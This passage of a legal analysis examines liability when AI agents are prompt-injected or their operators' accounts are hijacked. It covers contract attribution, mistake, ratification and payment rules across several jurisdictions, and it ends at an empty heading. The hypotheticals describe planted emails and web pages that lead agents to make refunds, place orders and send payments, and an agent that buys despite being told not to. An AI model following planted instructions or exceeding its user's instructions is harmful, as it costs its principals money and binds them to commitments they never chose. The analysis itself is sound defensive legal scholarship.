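The best argument against the claim is that the two attacks differ only in how a stranger's words reached the company's software. A hijacker also sends orders through the company's mail program and under its name, but nobody would call them the company's orders for that reason. UETA attributes a machine's output to its user because the user's intention lies behind it. In an injection, whoever planted the email intended the refund, and that person arguably also "uses the system for that purpose", in the words of article 7. The German view of passwords could also count against the customer, because an agent's email is weak evidence of what its operator wants if it is common knowledge that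 strangers can steer AI agents.

This argument is strongest when the planted text dictates the commitment and the agent passes it on. It is weaker when the agent reads a false complaint and decides that a refund is due, because that is ordinary deception, much like lying to a clerk. UNCITRAL's factors also favour attribution in most injections, because the operator deployed the agent and set its limits, while the injector supplied one piece of text. The only factor against attribution is benefit, since the injector gains from the commitment.

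The claim is probably right, then, when the counterparty is innocent and the agent routinely makes that kind of commitment, but it does not hold in every country. UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce lets a recipient rely on some messages even after proof that an unauthorised person sent them. In a country with that rule, a hijacker's order could bind the company as firmly as a promise from a prompt-injected agent.

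### Whether agency law fits software

The comparison with a clerk works only if the law can treat software as it treats an employee. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai and Riedl argue that agency law does not directly fit AI agents. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control, and software cannot agree to anything. The law also deters human agents from misconduct through the threat of lost pay, lawsuits and punishment, which cannot deter a program.

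*AI Agents are not ready* adds that the legal model assumes one principal and one agent, while several parties shape what an AI agent does, including the company that trained the model, the host, the developer and the user. This makes it harder to decide who should ultimately pay, but it need not affect the customer, because the Model Law leaves the operator free to pursue its suppliers separately.

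An operator might try to use the poor fit between agency law and software to escape liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists the two arguments principals typically make: that there was never an agency relationship, or that the agent exceeded its authority. The first argument achieves little with software, because a program that isn't a legal agent is a tool, and UETA, UNCITRAL and the *Moffatt* tribunal all attribute a tool's output to a person or company behind it. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues that bots are not agents because they cannot consent, but that the people who deploy them are still responsible. A recent California statute also stops defendants in harm cases from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. But Baker McKenzie points out that the statute preserves arguments about causation and foreseeability, so an operator there could still blame the attacker.

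The second argument is more promising. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests looking for an AI agent's actual authority in the user's commands, settings and permission switches, and in the kinds of task the user has repeatedly let it perform. Authority can also extend to details that nobody mentioned. In Desai and Riedl's example, an assistant who has to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m. pays $150 for one courier when others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to do this, because a reasonable person in that position could believe the employer would accept it.

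That test is harder to apply to a program that has just read a planted instruction. A court could ask how a reasonable human assistant would have understood the same email, or what the operator's settings allowed. If the settings let the agent issue refunds up to €1,000, a refund within that limit passes the second test even if it fails the first.

The size of the commitment also matters. *Acting with AI* (2026), which deals with liability for harm rather than contracts, describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities at Davos, and the agent commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. The paper argues that such a general request should not authorise so large a commitment, and that the developer or deployer may be liable if the system had no spending cap or confirmation step. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority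 to make contracts could share the blame.

These limits protect the operator only against claims based on actual authority. Hinojosa argues that courts should ask what the business led customers to believe, since customers cannot see a chatbot's instructions. This approach requires neither new law nor treating AI as a person. The Restatement's definition is compatible with it, because an "agent or other actor" can have apparent authority.

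Desai and Riedl also explain that the law protects outsiders this way because principals who could disown any contract would keep the profitable ones and cancel the rest, and nobody could safely deal with an agent. The problem is worse with software because a program has no money, whereas a human agent who exceeds their authority may be personally liable for the deal. If the operator isn't bound, the counterparty can only sue an attacker it will probably never find. This gives courts a good reason to be generous in attributing an agent's statements to its operator, at least when the counterparty did nothing wrong.

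### The motor order

Under German law, the order for motors probably does not commit the company. The attacker had no permission, and nobody at the company knew about the misuse. Apparent authority would require that the company could have noticed and stopped the misuse with proper care. Normally, the misuse must also have gone on for a while or happened repeatedly, and one order within 35 hours is unlikely to be enough. Under the eBay judgment, the company would not owe the €12,000 contract price even if the manager had written the password on a note beside the screen.

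The supplier's claim to the €2,500 is less certain. The eBay buyer sued for the value of a lost bargain, so the court did not have to decide whether a careless account holder must compensate someone for wasted expenses.

In the United States, section 9 of UETA leads to the same starting point, since the order was not the company's act. The supplier's best claim is estoppel. It would need evidence that the company was careless, such as an ignored security alert, and would also have to show that it was justified in relying on the order. That should be easy if it had filled many similar orders from the same address. If this was the company's first order for motors, or the delivery address was new, a court might ask why the supplier didn't call to confirm.

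The answer could change if the attacker told the agent to place the order instead of writing to the supplier directly. Read literally, Arizona's statute would attribute the order to the company, because the company's electronic agent sent it. Article 7 could lead to the opposite result, because the attacker, who was giving the instructions, had a strong claim to be the system's user at that moment. The supplier receives the same email either way, and it would be odd for its rights to depend on which program the attacker used. A court would therefore have good reason to read the Arizona statute narrowly and treat an order sent through a hijacked agent like one sent from a stolen mailbox.

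An earlier agreement between the two companies could matter more than any of this. Suppose their supply contract says that any order from the manager's address is binding. eBay's clause failed partly because the buyer and seller had not agreed to it with each other, whereas these two companies did agree to theirs. Article 7 likewise gives priority to a procedure that the parties have chosen. A German court might still strike down a standard clause that made the manager's company pay for misuse it could not have prevented. A clause requiring the supplier to call back about orders above €5,000 would help the manager's company, because the supplier skipped a check that would have exposed the fraud.

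### The refund promise

The €900 promise is easier to attribute, because answering customers was part of the agent's job. Under UETA's tool rule, the email counts as the company's act. It probably also does under article 7, in a country that has enacted it, even though nobody at the company expected the agent to send the email.

Attribution establishes only who made the promise. For the customer to collect the €900, a court would still have to find a legal basis for enforcing it. If the customer had returned faulty goods and was owed a refund anyway, the email adds little to their claim. If nothing was owed, the customer may have given nothing in exchange for the promise, which in common-law countries usually prevents it from being a contract. They could then claim whatever they lost by relying on the email, an approach that succeeded in *Moffatt*. A customer who had only read the email would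 have lost nothing, but one who had spent €200 on a replacement because they expected the refund would have a better case for recovering that €200.

This assumes that the customer is innocent. Hinojosa describes a social media post about a small UK business whose chatbot had no authority to give discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the chatbot to offer 80% off, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The business cancelled the order and returned the deposit. No court was involved, but a customer who worked that hard for a discount can hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the business meant to offer it. Nor can a customer who plants an email to obtain a refund. Apparent authority fails because the customer knows that their own manipulation produced the promise.

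The company should therefore find out who planted the email before it tells the customer that the promise was not the company's. Whether the company owes anything may depend on the email's headers and the customer's purchase history.

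## When a commitment is void, voidable or confirmed afterwards

Attribution determines whose statement a commitment was, but other defects and later events can change what the company owes. For example, the company may be able to get out of the refund promise even though its own agent made it, and it may come to owe €12,000 for motors that only an attacker ordered.

A void contract never had any effect, so nobody needs to cancel it. A voidable contract takes effect and stays in force unless the wronged party sets it aside.

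In English law, a written contract is void if someone forged the signature of the person it names, because that person never agreed to anything. If someone agrees to a contract because of a lie, it is usually voidable. Lord Nicholls explained in *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, that a victim of fraud does agree, though for a false reason. Suppose a fan buys a football shirt because the seller falsely claims that Bobby Moore wore it in the 1966 World Cup final. The fan can back out and claim damages, but until then there is a contract to buy that shirt.

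### Shogun Finance and the innocent buyer

The victim can refuse to perform whether the commitment is void or voidable. The distinction matters most when the goods have already passed to someone who knew nothing of the fraud.

Mondaq's *Fraud and the Hire Purchase Act* (2004) describes the fraud in *Shogun*. A fraudster took a Mr Patel's driving licence, which he had obtained dishonestly, to a car dealer and applied for hire purchase, an arrangement in which a finance company owns the car while the customer pays in instalments. He put Mr Patel's details on Shogun Finance's standard form and forged his signature. Shogun checked Mr Patel's credit, compared the signatures and accepted. The fraudster paid a deposit, partly with a cheque that later bounced, and took the car. Chandler and Devenney's *Mistake as to Identity and the Threads of Objectivity* gives the price as about £22,250. The fraudster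 sold the car for about £17,000 to a Mr Hudson, who bought it in good faith, and then disappeared.

Normally, a seller can't pass on ownership they don't have. A UK statute makes an exception for private buyers of cars that are on hire purchase, but only if the seller was the customer under the hire-purchase agreement. Hudson's case therefore depended on whether the fraudster had an agreement with Shogun. The Lords held, by three votes to two, that he did not. The form named Mr Patel, and Shogun had been willing to deal only with the man whose credit it had checked. Shogun had no contract with Mr Patel either, because he had not signed the form. As a result, Shogun could claim the car or its value from Hudson.

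If the contract had been voidable, Hudson would have kept the car unless Shogun had set the contract aside before he bought it.

Two older English cases, both in McKendrick's *Contract Law*, show how much can depend on how the parties dealt with each other. In *Cundy v Lindsay* (1878), a man called Blenkarn ordered linen by letter and signed so that his name looked like that of Blenkiron & Co, a respectable firm in the same street. The contract was void, so the innocent firm that had bought 250 dozen handkerchiefs from him had to pay the manufacturer for them. In *Phillips v Brooks* (1919), a man walked into a jeweller's shop, said he was Sir George Bullough, and left with a £450 ring, which he pledged for a loan of £350. The innocent lender won because the jeweller had meant to sell to the person in front of him, which made the contract only voidable.

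Lord Nicholls, who dissented in *Shogun*, found this distinction unconvincing, since a cheat is lying to get credit whether he claims to be rich or to be a particular rich man. He has a point, but the majority's rule still applies to written contracts in England.

Orders that AI agents send and receive are nearly always in writing. Suppose the attacker had the motors delivered to a rented warehouse and sold them to a repair shop. The supplier meant to sell to the company named on the order, which had ordered nothing. Under *Shogun*, the supplier would still own the motors and could claim them or their value from the repair shop. The result would probably be different if the attacker had invented a firm instead of impersonating a real one. In an 1897 case that McKendrick describes, a seller of metal wire dealt with a fictitious "Hallam & Co". The court held that the seller had contracted with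 whoever wrote the letters, and the innocent buyer kept the wire.

### When the other side knows about a mistake

A company that cannot deny making a commitment may still argue that it made a mistake. Lawyers call this unilateral mistake, because only one party is mistaken. The argument rarely works unless the other side knew, or should have known, about the mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes two versions of the rule.

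The common-law version makes the contract void, but the company has to show that it was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and that the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can infer that knowledge from what a reasonable person would have noticed, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing.

A mistake about the surrounding facts is not enough to free someone from a contract. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The judges held that this belief would not free him, even if the farmer knew of it, unless the farmer also knew that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats.

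The second version makes the contract voidable and comes from equity, a body of rules that English courts developed to soften the common law. It applies when the other side knew or should have known about the mistake and also acted unconscionably, for example by exploiting it. Singapore's courts accept this version but have not decided whether it covers mistakes about facts outside the contract's terms. English authorities mostly doubt that it exists.

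### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so the program stopped making new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Six days later, so few offers were left that the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

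The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had also run out of market data. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for this situation. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, at roughly 250 times the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

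Nobody on either side knew about the trades as they happened. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the court looked at what the programmer knew. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. The court considered his knowledge from the writing of the program until the contracts formed, so that nobody could discover a mistake partway through and quietly let the program profit from it.

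The trial judge had found that the programmer chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened, and that he had not thought in detail about what might cause a trade at that price. The morning after the trades, B2C2 sent Quoine a message headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts existed by then, so what B2C2 knew that morning did not count.

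The appeal judges also held that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contracts. The contracts were therefore valid. Quoine's terms said a filled order was "irreversible", so Quoine breached them by reversing the trades. Quoine relied on a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this notice had never become part of its contract with B2C2.

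One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He started from the premise that any human looking at the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

His approach seems better suited to AI agents. The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, and the developer of a language model can't know in advance how it will respond to a particular order. If only the developer's knowledge counted, a supplier could avoid knowing about any mistake by leaving all its orders to software. But the majority also counted what the person running a program learned before the contract formed. If a sales employee notices that an order makes no sense and lets the supplier's agent accept it anyway, a court could hold that against the supplier. UNCITRAL considered a rule for assessing a party's state of mind by how its system was designed and deployed, but left the question to judges.

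The majority also gave an example close to prompt injection. If B lies to A, and A therefore accepts an offer from C, who neither knew of the lie nor took part in it, the contract between A and C stands.

### Article 8 on unexpected actions

Article 8 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting offers a broader escape in countries that choose to include it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A company would have to satisfy two conditions:

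1. It could not reasonably have expected what its automated system did.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

If both are true, the other party cannot rely on the action to claim that a contract exists or contains a particular term, or that the company broke one.

This test is easier to satisfy than either version of unilateral mistake in Singapore. The company doesn't have to show a mistake about a term or sharp practice, and it is enough that the other party should have known. *Quoine* might have been decided differently under article 8, since the two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate. The harder issue would be what B2C2 should have known while its staff were asleep. B2C2 could also have argued that the word "irreversible" in the exchange's rules was an agreement to the contrary.

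Operators may have trouble with the first condition because prompt injection is a known risk, and a customer could argue that a company should expect its agent to make a false promise now and then. But under UNCITRAL's guide, the test depends on the particular action and its circumstances, including the type of transaction and what is usual between the parties. One suggestion during the drafting was that an action is unexpected if the party would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had it known of the action from the start. A company that lets its agent refund up to €1,000 expects some €900 refunds, but not to people who are owed nothing. A court could reasonably take either view, and the second condition will probably decide most cases.

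### Section 10 of UETA

In the United States, section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors that occur when parties send each other electronic records. Its first rule, as set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, applies if the parties agreed on a security procedure to detect changes or errors. If only one party followed the procedure and it would have revealed the problem to the other, the party that followed it can avoid the effect of the faulty record.

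The second rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, they might type 100 instead of 10 into a supplier's ordering system. To be protected, the individual must promptly report the error and say that they did not intend to be bound. They must also take reasonable steps to return anything they received, or destroy it if the other party asks, and must not have used it or benefited from it.

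In all other cases, ordinary law, including the law of mistake, applies along with the terms of the parties' contract. The Maine Legislature's *Effect of Change or Error* adds that the parties cannot contract out of this rule or the protection for individuals.

Section 10 will rarely help an operator whose agent an attacker has misled. The second rule protects individuals who deal with the operator's agent, not the operator, and it does not cover companies. The first rule could help if the company and the supplier had agreed that the supplier would confirm every order by a code, and the supplier skipped this step. Even then, the supplier could reply that there was no transmission error, because it received exactly what the attacker sent. The company's better argument would still be that the order was not its own.

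### How a company confirms a deal it never made

Ratification means accepting an act that someone has already done in your name without authority. It applies retroactively, so if the company ratifies the motor order on Friday, the order binds the company as if the manager had placed it on Monday. German law also allows this, as the court noted in the eBay judgment.

The person ratifying has to know what they are accepting. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. DeMott's *Ratification* gives a Colorado example from 2008. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and vanished. The client then received $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued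 that by keeping this money, the client had ratified the settlement. The court declined to find ratification without looking further into the facts, because the client had signed nothing stating that taking the fund's money would approve the settlement.

The law also limits whose acts a company can ratify. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports that, in a case about an unlawful advertising text message, the court held that businesses could not ratify the act of a sender that neither acted nor claimed to act as their agent. The hijacker's order probably meets this requirement, because it is in the purchasing manager's name and so claims to come from someone who acts for the company.

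A company can ratify a commitment without saying so. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Ratification* (1984), a person tacitly ratifies an obligation if they accept its benefit knowing that someone took it on for them without authority. If the factory manager has read the incident report and installs the motors anyway, the company would probably owe the full €12,000. Installing them before anyone knew about the attack would not ratify the order. Some other countries have a stricter test. DeMott notes that South African law infers ratification from conduct only if no other reasonable explanation exists. In some circumstances, a company's silence after it learns of an order can also count against it.

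### Can the agent ratify by carrying on?

Suppose the company regains the account on Wednesday, but nobody removes the order from the agent's task ledger. On Thursday the agent pays a €4,000 deposit and emails the supplier to confirm the delivery date. The supplier buys more materials.

Nobody at the company has decided anything, so this should not be ratification in the strict sense. Records that nobody has read are a poor basis for finding a conscious decision, though the supplier might argue that the company had full knowledge because its systems held both the order and the evidence of the break-in. Chest of Books' *What Amounts To Ratification*, from an older US treatise, describes someone promising an employee house rent on top of his wages without the authority to offer it. The employer did not ratify that promise by paying his wages, because it didn't know about the rent.

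The supplier has a better argument in estoppel. DeMott explains that in common-law systems, a company that appeared to ratify a deal may be unable to deny it if the supplier reasonably relied on that appearance to its detriment. On Thursday the company's own agent paid money and confirmed a date, which gave the supplier very clear confirmation, and under UETA's tool rule both acts count as the company's. The company also knew by then that someone had been giving false orders through the manager's account, so a court is unlikely to have much sympathy for it.

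The same deposit on Tuesday would have been weaker evidence that the company accepted the order, because the attacker still controlled the account and nobody at the company knew. So an agent that keeps working after the company discovers the attack can make the company owe money on an order that had bound nobody, and the cost may grow with each payment or message.

### All or nothing

If the attacker's order gets the company cheap motors but also commits it to pay in advance and waives the warranty, the company cannot keep the price and reject the other terms. Chest of Books' *Authorization By Ratification*, from an older US textbook, says of a person in this position that "if he ratifies part he ratifies all".

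DeMott explains that letting the company ratify only the good terms would be unfair to the supplier. The power to ratify already works like a free option, because the company can watch the market and accept the order only if prices rise. Meanwhile, the supplier may turn down other customers because it thinks it has a sale. If the company could also choose among the terms, the supplier would be left with a deal it never agreed to. Under most US authority, the supplier can also withdraw until the company ratifies.

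The rule applies to each transaction separately. Accepting the motor order would not oblige the company to accept the false bank details, even though the same attacker created both on the same night.

### Giving back what changed hands

If the motor order is void, the supplier cannot claim the €12,000 price, but it may still have a claim to restitution, which makes a person return a benefit they should not keep. Under the test that the Singapore Court of Appeal applied in *Quoine*, the supplier would have to show that the company received a benefit at the supplier's expense and that it would be unjust for the company to keep it. A valid contract normally defeats the claim, because a person may keep what a contract entitles them to. Quoine therefore could not use restitution to justify reversing the trades.

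If the company has received the motors, it should return them. If it has already used them, it should pay what they are worth, which may be more or less than the price the attacker agreed to. By the same principle, the company should get back any deposit it paid under the void order.

Restitution does not help the supplier recover the €2,500 it spent preparing the order, because the company received nothing of value from that work. The supplier still needs estoppel to recover that money.

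### Classifying the four commitments

| Commitment | Starting position | Facts that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Motor order, €12,000 | No contract with the company | The two companies had agreed that any order from the manager's address is binding, or the company ratifies |
| 2. Bank-account rule, €7,000 paid | No contract and nobody to whom the company owes it | The vendor really did change its account |
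| 3. Refund promise, €900 | The company's own promise, if there is a legal basis for enforcing it | The customer planted the email or should have realised something was wrong |
| 4. Contract renewal, €3,000 | A valid contract | Someone impersonated the manager on the phone, or the other side lied to the manager |

If an earlier agreement makes the motor order binding, it matters what the supplier knew or should have known. If the order was for ten times the usual quantity, to be delivered to an unfamiliar address, the supplier might lose under article 8 because it should have known that the company did not expect the order.

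The company can remove the bank-account rule without any legal analysis. Its contract with the vendor is separate, and it still has to pay the vendor's genuine invoices.

The refund depends most on the facts. If the customer planted the email, the company can set the promise aside because of the customer's fraud. If a stranger planted it and the customer suspected nothing, the Singapore court's example of A, B and C suggests that the company cannot set the promise aside for fraud alone. In an intermediate case, the customer had no part in the attack but received an unexpected promise of €900 without having returned anything or complained. The common-law rule on mistake would probably not help the company here, even if the customer saw the error, because the company was wrong about whether it owed a refund, not about the terms of its promise. Article 8 would help, since the customer should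 have known that the company did not expect to pay.

The renewal would be void if an impostor made the call and the manager knew nothing about it. If the manager made the call but the other party lied about, say, its prices, the contract would be voidable, and the company would have to decide whether to set it aside. Without evidence of either, cancelling the renewal just because it falls within the 35 hours would repeat Quoine's error of reversing a valid contract.

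## Payments ordered from a hijacked account

Nobody can enforce the false bank details against the company, but €7,000 has already left its account. Whether its bank has to return the money depends on payment law, which can lead to a different result than contract law. A hijacker's order to a supplier usually creates no contract with the account holder, but a bank can sometimes treat a hijacker's payment order as the account holder's own and refuse a refund.

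Banks check payment orders by a method agreed with the customer in advance, partly because they process too many orders too quickly to phone every customer. When a company loses money through a hijacked account, who bears the loss depends mainly on how good that method was, whether the bank followed it, and how the attacker got in. Consumers have much stronger protection.

### Business accounts in the United States

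Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that US states have adopted, covers wire transfers and similar business payments. Under section 4A-202, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), an order is the customer's if the customer authorised it or agency law binds them to it. An order that fails this test still counts as the customer's if three conditions are met:

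1. The bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure for checking orders.
2. The procedure is a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorised orders.
3. The bank proves that it acted in good faith, followed the procedure and respected any recorded limits the customer had set.

A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable by considering, among other things, the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A procedure that suits a shop with a few small bills may therefore be too weak for a factory that sends large sums abroad. A weaker procedure still counts as reasonable if the customer refused a reasonable one that the bank offered, such as a call before the first payment to a new account, and agreed in a record to be bound by the weaker one.

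Under an exception in Section 4A-203, set out in the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the bank cannot keep the money if the customer proves that the attacker had no link to the customer's side. The customer must show that it never trusted the attacker with payment orders or the security procedure, and that the attacker never gained access to its transmitting facilities. It must also show that any information that helped the attacker defeat the procedure did not come from a source the customer controlled.

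A company could meet this test if the thief broke into the bank's own systems, but not if the thief tricked an employee into revealing a password. This is true even if the employee was careful, because the exception applies "regardless of how the information was obtained or whether the customer was at fault". The company also has to prove that something did not happen, which is difficult without good login records.

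A bank that has no right to the money must refund it with interest. The New York State Senate's *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report* gives the customer a reasonable time, at most 90 days after the bank's notice of the payment, to report the problem. A customer who carelessly misses this deadline loses only the interest. At 5% a year, 100 days' interest on €7,000 would be about €96. Under the New York State Senate's *Preclusion of Objection to Debit of Customer's Account* (2014), a customer who does not object within one year of receiving the notice loses the right to the refund itself.

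### Consumer accounts in the United States

Regulation E, a federal rule, protects accounts people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Its limits on a consumer's liability, set out in the eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, depend on how quickly the consumer reports the loss or theft of a card, code or other means of getting into the account.

A consumer who reports within two business days of learning of the loss bears at most $50. After that the limit is $500, and any amount above the first $50 must come from transfers that an earlier report would have prevented. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* gives an example. A thief steals a debit card on Monday, and the owner notices that day but does not report it until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600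 on Thursday, the owner bears $500. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the owner bears $150.

The third limit applies when a consumer does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it. The consumer can then be liable for the full amount of later transfers, if the bank shows that a timely report would have stopped them.

A consumer's carelessness, such as writing a PIN on their debit card, does not raise these limits, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. The same comment explains that a bank cannot raise them by contract.

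### The EU rules

The EU rules come from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015, which each member state has put into national law. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. Without that consent, the bank must normally refund the payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the customer and reports them to the authorities.

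Under the EU rule, a consumer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone stole or misused their card or login, but nothing if they could not have detected the theft or misuse before the payment. The cap does not apply if the consumer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent, so the rule is harsher on careless customers than Regulation E is. Consumers must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay once they know of it, and no later than 13 months after the debit.

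Companies have less protection because PSD2 lets a bank and a business customer agree to drop the €50 cap and the rules on who has to prove what, and to set a different reporting deadline. A company in the EU therefore needs to check its bank contract to know who bears a loss.

In November 2025 the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation. The regulation has a transition period of more than a year, so the PSD2 rules still applied in December 2026. It would make banks refund consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, but it would not help a company whose attacker posed as its purchasing manager.

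### Is a payment by an injected agent unauthorised?

Suppose a US consumer gives an AI agent their bank login so it can pay bills. The agent reads an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page and sends the attacker $7,000. The consumer chose the agent and gave it access, but did not want this payment.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. Regulation E excludes from this definition transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

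Banks can argue that this exclusion covers the agent. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives access to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert published on Mondaq, the law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled that a user who hands credentials to a third party, "human or AI", bears the consequences. Goodwin makes exceptions where the user has told the bank to stop or the bank has breached its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, says more cautiously that the usual limits on consumer liability "may not apply when agents are involved".

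The consumer can reply that the attacker initiated the payment and used the agent only as a tool. The CFPB's FAQs treat a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and pays with the mobile wallet on it, even though the consumer set up the wallet. The consumer can also point out that the exclusion applies only to a "person", which the regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines as a natural person or an organisation, and that software is neither.

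That last point is weaker than it looks, because the bank can answer that the consumer gave access to an organisation, the company that runs the agent. Or the bank can accept that the agent is only a tool but argue that it was the consumer's tool, so no other person initiated the payment.

The bank probably has the better argument if the attacker used only prompt injection, because the attacker never obtained the login or took over an account. The agent is then most like a relative who has the consumer's card and believes a scammer's story. The consumer has a much better case if the attacker broke into the agent's provider, stole the login and used it. The CFPB classifies the transfer as unauthorised in almost the same situation, where a fraudster hacks a merchant that holds a consumer's account details.

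So a consumer could lose $7,000 in one attack and $50 in the other without being able to tell which had happened. Regulators have good reason to settle the matter, but Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. PSD2 leaves a similar gap, since a bank could argue that a payer who let an agent make payments had consented to the ones it made.

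### What banks and regulators did in 2026

*Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America, ING, New Zealand's ASB and Capital One, warned on 22 September that AI shopping agents could increase fraud and put customers' data at risk. According to 金融界's *美银等多家银行警告：“AI 代购”或增加诈骗、欺诈和数据隐私泄露风险* (2026), the banks found that consumers did not know whether they would be protected if something went wrong, or whom to ask for help. The banks also warned that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. Among other measures, they proposed requiring disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction.

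Several large US banks then changed their terms in their own favour. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November and cover both business and consumer accounts. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes them as treating an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The Korean journalist 송태섭 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citibank made customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, and lists JPMorgan, PNC, Citizens and Bank of America among the other banks that changed their terms. By contrast, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes American Express as the only credit card provider that, in November, offered protection against an agent's mistaken purchases.

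These terms may give the banks more protection than the law allows. US law voids any agreement in which a consumer waives rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements. If a hacker's transfer is unauthorised under that regulation, Citibank cannot make it authorised by contract. The terms matter more in a prompt injection, where the law is unclear and a bank can cite them as evidence that the customer gave the agent real authority.

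Article 4A limits such terms for companies too. In New York, a bank and its customer generally cannot contract out of sections 4A-202 and 4A-203, so a clause that treats every agent's order as authorised should not protect a bank that skipped its own security procedure.

On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents were unfair. The Federal Trade Commission seems less likely to support new legislation. According to Chargeflow, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, though he also warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

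### Google's signed mandates

Better records could settle some of these disputes. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the user's task.

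Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide such links. It uses mandates, which are digital records signed with a cryptographic key. The launch version had three:

| Mandate | What it records |
|---|---|
| Cart mandate | The exact items and price that a user approves while present |
| Intent mandate | Limits, such as a maximum price, that a user sets before leaving the agent to buy alone |
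| Payment mandate | Information for the bank and card network, including whether an agent took part and whether the user was present |

Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. If a user signed a limit of $30 and the agent spent $300, the bank can see that the purchase exceeded the limit. This helps in an injection because planted text that changes what the agent does still can't change what the user has already signed.

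A signed mandate helps less if the injected payment stays within its limits. A user might sign a mandate to buy office supplies for up to $500 a month. Later, a planted instruction leads the agent to a fake shop, where it spends $400 on printer ink that never arrives. The signature is genuine and the amount is within the limit, so the payment looks authorized in the record even though an attacker chose the seller.

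A valid signature also shows only which key signed, not who used it. A hijacker may find the manager's device unlocked, or use the manager's account to register a new key on the hijacker's own phone. Either way, the signature is valid even though the manager didn't approve the payment. The hijacker could also trick the manager into signing by having a compromised agent display a false description of the payment.

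In a business dispute, a hijacker's signature could help the bank. If the company and its bank had chosen signed mandates as their security procedure, the order could count as the company's under section 4A-202. For a US consumer, the signature would only be evidence of authorization, because Regulation E depends on actual authority. Similarly, under PSD2, a record that someone used a consumer's login or card does not necessarily prove that the consumer consented to the payment.

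The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST to find or develop standards for verifying that a user authorized an agent. But it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service.

### Who bears the €7,000?

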